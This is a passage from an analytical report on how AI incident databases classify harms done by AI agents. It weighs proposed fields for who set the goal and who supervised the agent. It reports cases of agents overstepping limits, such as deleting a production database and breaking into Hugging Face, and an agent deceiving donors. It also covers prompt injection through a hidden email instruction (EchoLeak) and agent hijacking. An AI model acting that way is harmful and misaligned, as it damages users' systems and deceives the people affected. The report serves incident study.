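Levels are recorded inconsistently. Of 17 consecutive entries that the OECD dated 3 and 4 October 2026, ten had a level. Two entries described the same deepfake video of the actress Janhvi Kapoor, but one was labelled "human-in-the-loop" and the other had no level. Of two entries on AI-driven attacks against South Korean banks, only one had a level, "human-out-of-the-loop". An entry about Google suspending a reward programme after receiving a large number of AI-written bug reports had the same level, although nothing in the entry indicates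 that AI systems had submitted the reports by themselves.

Incidents that clearly involve an AI agent can also lack an autonomy level. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an "autonomous AI coding agent" but displays no level of autonomy. A count of "human-out-of-the-loop" entries would therefore miss some obvious agent incidents and include some doubtful ones.

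Another criterion in the OECD framework may be more useful for delegated harm. It covers how the AI system relates to the incident, is mandatory, and lets the person reporting select several answers. For the charity fraud, these could include both "direct cause" and "overreliance and intentional misuse", so the person reporting would not have to choose between the agent and the fraudster. However, the second answer covers both the volunteer, who relied too much on an agent, and the fraudster, who misused one. Only the free text beside it could distinguish them.

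### Causal factors and the logs they need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a framework for investigating incidents rather than labels for counting them. It divides causal factors into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a badly chosen tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

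One incident can involve all three factors. In the case of the invented flood, the developer might have trained the agent to value results over honesty (system), the volunteer might have asked only for "more donations" (context), and the agent might have misread what the volunteer would accept (cognitive error). Each factor suggests a different fix. The framework fits the charity fraud less well because it defines a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task, and the fraudster's agent performed its task.

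To tell which factors were present, an investigator needs the records that the paper asks developers and deployers to keep. The activity logs should include the user's instructions, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. The tool records should show what the tools allowed the agent to do and how it got access. In serious cases, the investigator may also need access to the system itself.

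The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in 2025 that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private information. Public sources were not enough to determine whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Even full logs might not settle this, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

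Logs also expire, and retention rules could leave investigators with better evidence about misuse than about accidents. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under such a policy, the fraudster's instructions could be kept much longer than the volunteer's. If a donor discovered after three months that there had been no flood, the best evidence of what the volunteer had asked for might be gone.

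*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) first divides harm by agents according to whether the operator, the person running the agent, is malicious or benign. It then divides the benign cases into agent-side, operator-side and environment-side failures. This settles whose intent counts, which the MIT definitions leave open. But when an outsider hijacks an agent to cause harm, the scheme classifies the harm as unintentional because the operator is benign.

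### Precise questions and relevance scores

Two other proposals would change how researchers count incidents without adding fields for delegation. Mengesha and colleagues propose SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe), in which an analyst fills in the four terms of the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

Their worked example is about conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

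For delegated harm, an analyst could ask how many of the fundraising tasks that people give to agents each year result in the agent deceiving donors without instructions to do so. This wording includes the volunteer and excludes the fraudster. SORT shows that the analyst needs to know what each user asked for, but someone would still have to find that out. SORT also works poorly for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

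The other proposal comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which has suggested relevance scores for its tracker. The initiative's example gives scores for the seven domains, but the same method could apply to the categories Human, AI and Other.

Such scores would need a clear meaning. Scott Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that MJ Rathbun had attacked without its operator's direction, so a coder might score that case 0.75 for AI. A coder might also give the Hugging Face break-in 0.75, because the agents did most of the harm and OpenAI's poor isolation contributed the rest. Adding the two scores would produce a meaningless total, because the first measures doubt that better evidence could remove and the second divides responsibility for facts that most people accept.

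Graded scores may also be hard to apply consistently. In the MIT pilot, two reviewers rated the severity of harms, and their agreement was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The MIT group also notes that language models tend to give ratings within a narrow range. Neither result comes from relevance scores, but both are reasons to test relevance scores before using them in published trends.

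### Five questions about each incident

A database could record five things about delegated harm in separate fields: who set the harmful goal, who carried it out, whether the act was within the agent's instructions, how closely a person supervised the agent, and whether an outsider interfered. A harmful goal here means either the harm itself or an aim that someone chose to pursue by harmful means.

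No scheme covers all five.

| Question | AIR | OECD reporting framework | *Who Owns This Agent?* | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the harmful goal? | Partly, if misuse began the event | Partly, as intentional misuse | Yes, for the operator | No |
| Who carried it out? | Yes | Partly, as direct cause or contributing factor | Covers agents only | Covers agents only |
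| Was it within the instructions? | No | No | Partly, as an agent-side failure | Partly, as a cognitive error |
| How closely did a person supervise? | Yes, during the event | Only the system's maximum autonomy | No | No |
| Did an outsider interfere? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The question about instructions has the weakest coverage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to covering it with the category "boundary violation", for agents that went beyond what users understood they had delegated. This is one of 12 failure types the paper identifies in 695 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC.

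The next table recodes the five incidents from the AIID on all five questions.

| Incident | Who set the harmful goal | Who carried it out | Within the instructions | Human supervision | Outsider interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1263 (GTG-1002) | The hackers | Mostly the agent | Yes overall, unknown for single steps | A few key decisions per campaign | None reported |
| 1373 (MJ Rathbun) | Unknown | Probably the agent | Unknown | Very little, by the operator's account | None reported |
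| 1604 (Hugging Face) | The agents | The agents | No | No approval of single steps | None reported |
| 1680 (Cline) | An outsider | The agent in part, then whoever published the release | No | Unknown | Yes |
| 1152 (Replit) | Apparently nobody | The agent | No | No approval of single commands | None reported |

Under the most natural reading of the MIT definitions, GTG-1002 and Cline are labeled Human and the other three cases are labeled AI. In four of the ten possible pairs, then, both cases have the same label.

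The new fields clearly separate two of the four incidents, GTG-1002 and Cline, which differ in whether the agent followed its instructions and whether an outsider interfered. The Hugging Face and Replit incidents differ only in whether anyone set a harmful goal.

The two pairs that include MJ Rathbun are less certain. If its operator told the truth, the agent set the goal and carried it out with little supervision, and the post attacking Shambaugh probably went beyond its instructions. The case would then closely resemble Hugging Face. If the operator ordered the post, the case would be more like GTG-1002. The five fields can't make up for the missing messages between the operator and the agent, but they do show which facts are missing.

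Separate fields can also leave out what an agent did once it had reason to think it was causing real harm. The two Anthropic models that differed in whether they stopped on recognising a real target could have the same answers to all five questions, so distinguishing them would take a sixth field.

### What more fields cost

The table has several unknowns even though the five incidents are unusually well documented, and ordinary press reports contain less detail. Wang and colleagues coded autonomy only as low or high because reports rarely describe approval requirements or background operation consistently enough for finer coding. Their kappa of 0.85 measures agreement on which incidents to include, not agreement on autonomy.

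Even finding the cases that need the extra fields can be hard. Wang and colleagues searched by product name, by tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then checked 280 of the 2,775 incidents that the search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all qualifying incidents. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include some chatbots, so a narrower study might miss fewer.

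More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. Suppose two coders match on each field 90% of the time and their disagreements are independent. They will match on both of two fields in 81% of cases, but on all five in only 59%. If they match on each field 80% of the time, they will match on all five in only 33% of cases. In practice, disagreements tend to cluster in the same difficult cases, so the rate of full agreement would be somewhat higher. The problem also matters less to an analyst who wants to count only one field, such as interference by outsiders.

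People's roles may be harder to code consistently than subject matter. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used two language models to code AI incidents. Across three runs, agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk and 0.66–0.84 for who had deployed the system. The paper uses the EU AI Act's definitions, which don't count a private user as a deployer. The AIID, by contrast, lists hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta. The "deployer" fields in two databases could therefore include different kinds of people.

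Two models can agree on a code that is wrong. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how AI harms end, two models coded the incidents, and the author settled their disagreements about agents. The author also rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five (21%). That rate comes from difficult cases and doesn't apply to the whole dataset, but delegated harm is likely to produce many such cases.

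New codes can also break a time series. If editors began recording supervision in January 2027, a chart would show no unsupervised agents before then. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, categories have to keep up with technology, but continual revision makes the years hard to compare. Recoding old incidents would solve this only where the old reports contain the necessary details.

### Keeping the Human and AI labels

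Sidhu and colleagues argue that a repository can use several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question. A database could keep the Human and AI labels for continuity and add the new fields beside them. Keeping the old labels would be unnecessary if anyone could work them out from the new fields. As a small test of this, the table shows the label that each of three simple rules would give to the five incidents.

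| Rule | GTG-1002 | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face | Cline | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever gave the agent its task | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Whoever carried out the harm | AI | AI | AI | AI or Human | AI |
| Whoever set the harmful goal | Human | Unknown | AI | Human | No label |

The AIID has recorded MIT labels for two of these incidents, Human for GTG-1002 and AI for Replit. None of the three rules gives both labels, but a combined rule does. It selects whoever set the harmful goal or, if nobody did, whoever carried out the harm. It also gives the most natural labels for Hugging Face and Cline.

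Two recorded labels are a very weak test of the combined rule, though, and other labels in the AIID may not fit it. For example, the rule would label as Human any incident in which a person deliberately used AI to do harm, even if its hosted label is AI. Researchers would need to apply the rule to a large sample before relying on it to reproduce the old series. Until then, there is a good case for keeping the Human and AI labels, because a database that dropped them would lose a trend it might not be able to reconstruct.

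The main risk is that readers will keep quoting the simpler figure. Extra fields improve published statistics only if the charts use them, and the MIT tracker's main charts leave out the extra detail the tracker already stores.

A database could start by adding one yes-or-no field for whether an agent did the harm while working on a person's task. Coders could often fill it in without knowing anyone's motive. The database could then publish its Human share as a range. AIR's researchers have done something similar with their flag for debatable cases. They found real harm in 33% of the records in which the agent acted, and reassigning the flagged records could move that figure to between 27% and 42%.

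Editors could then reserve the five questions for delegated cases and answer them as evidence arrives. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's template for serious incidents works similarly, with a likely cause given at first and the definitive root causes left to the final report.
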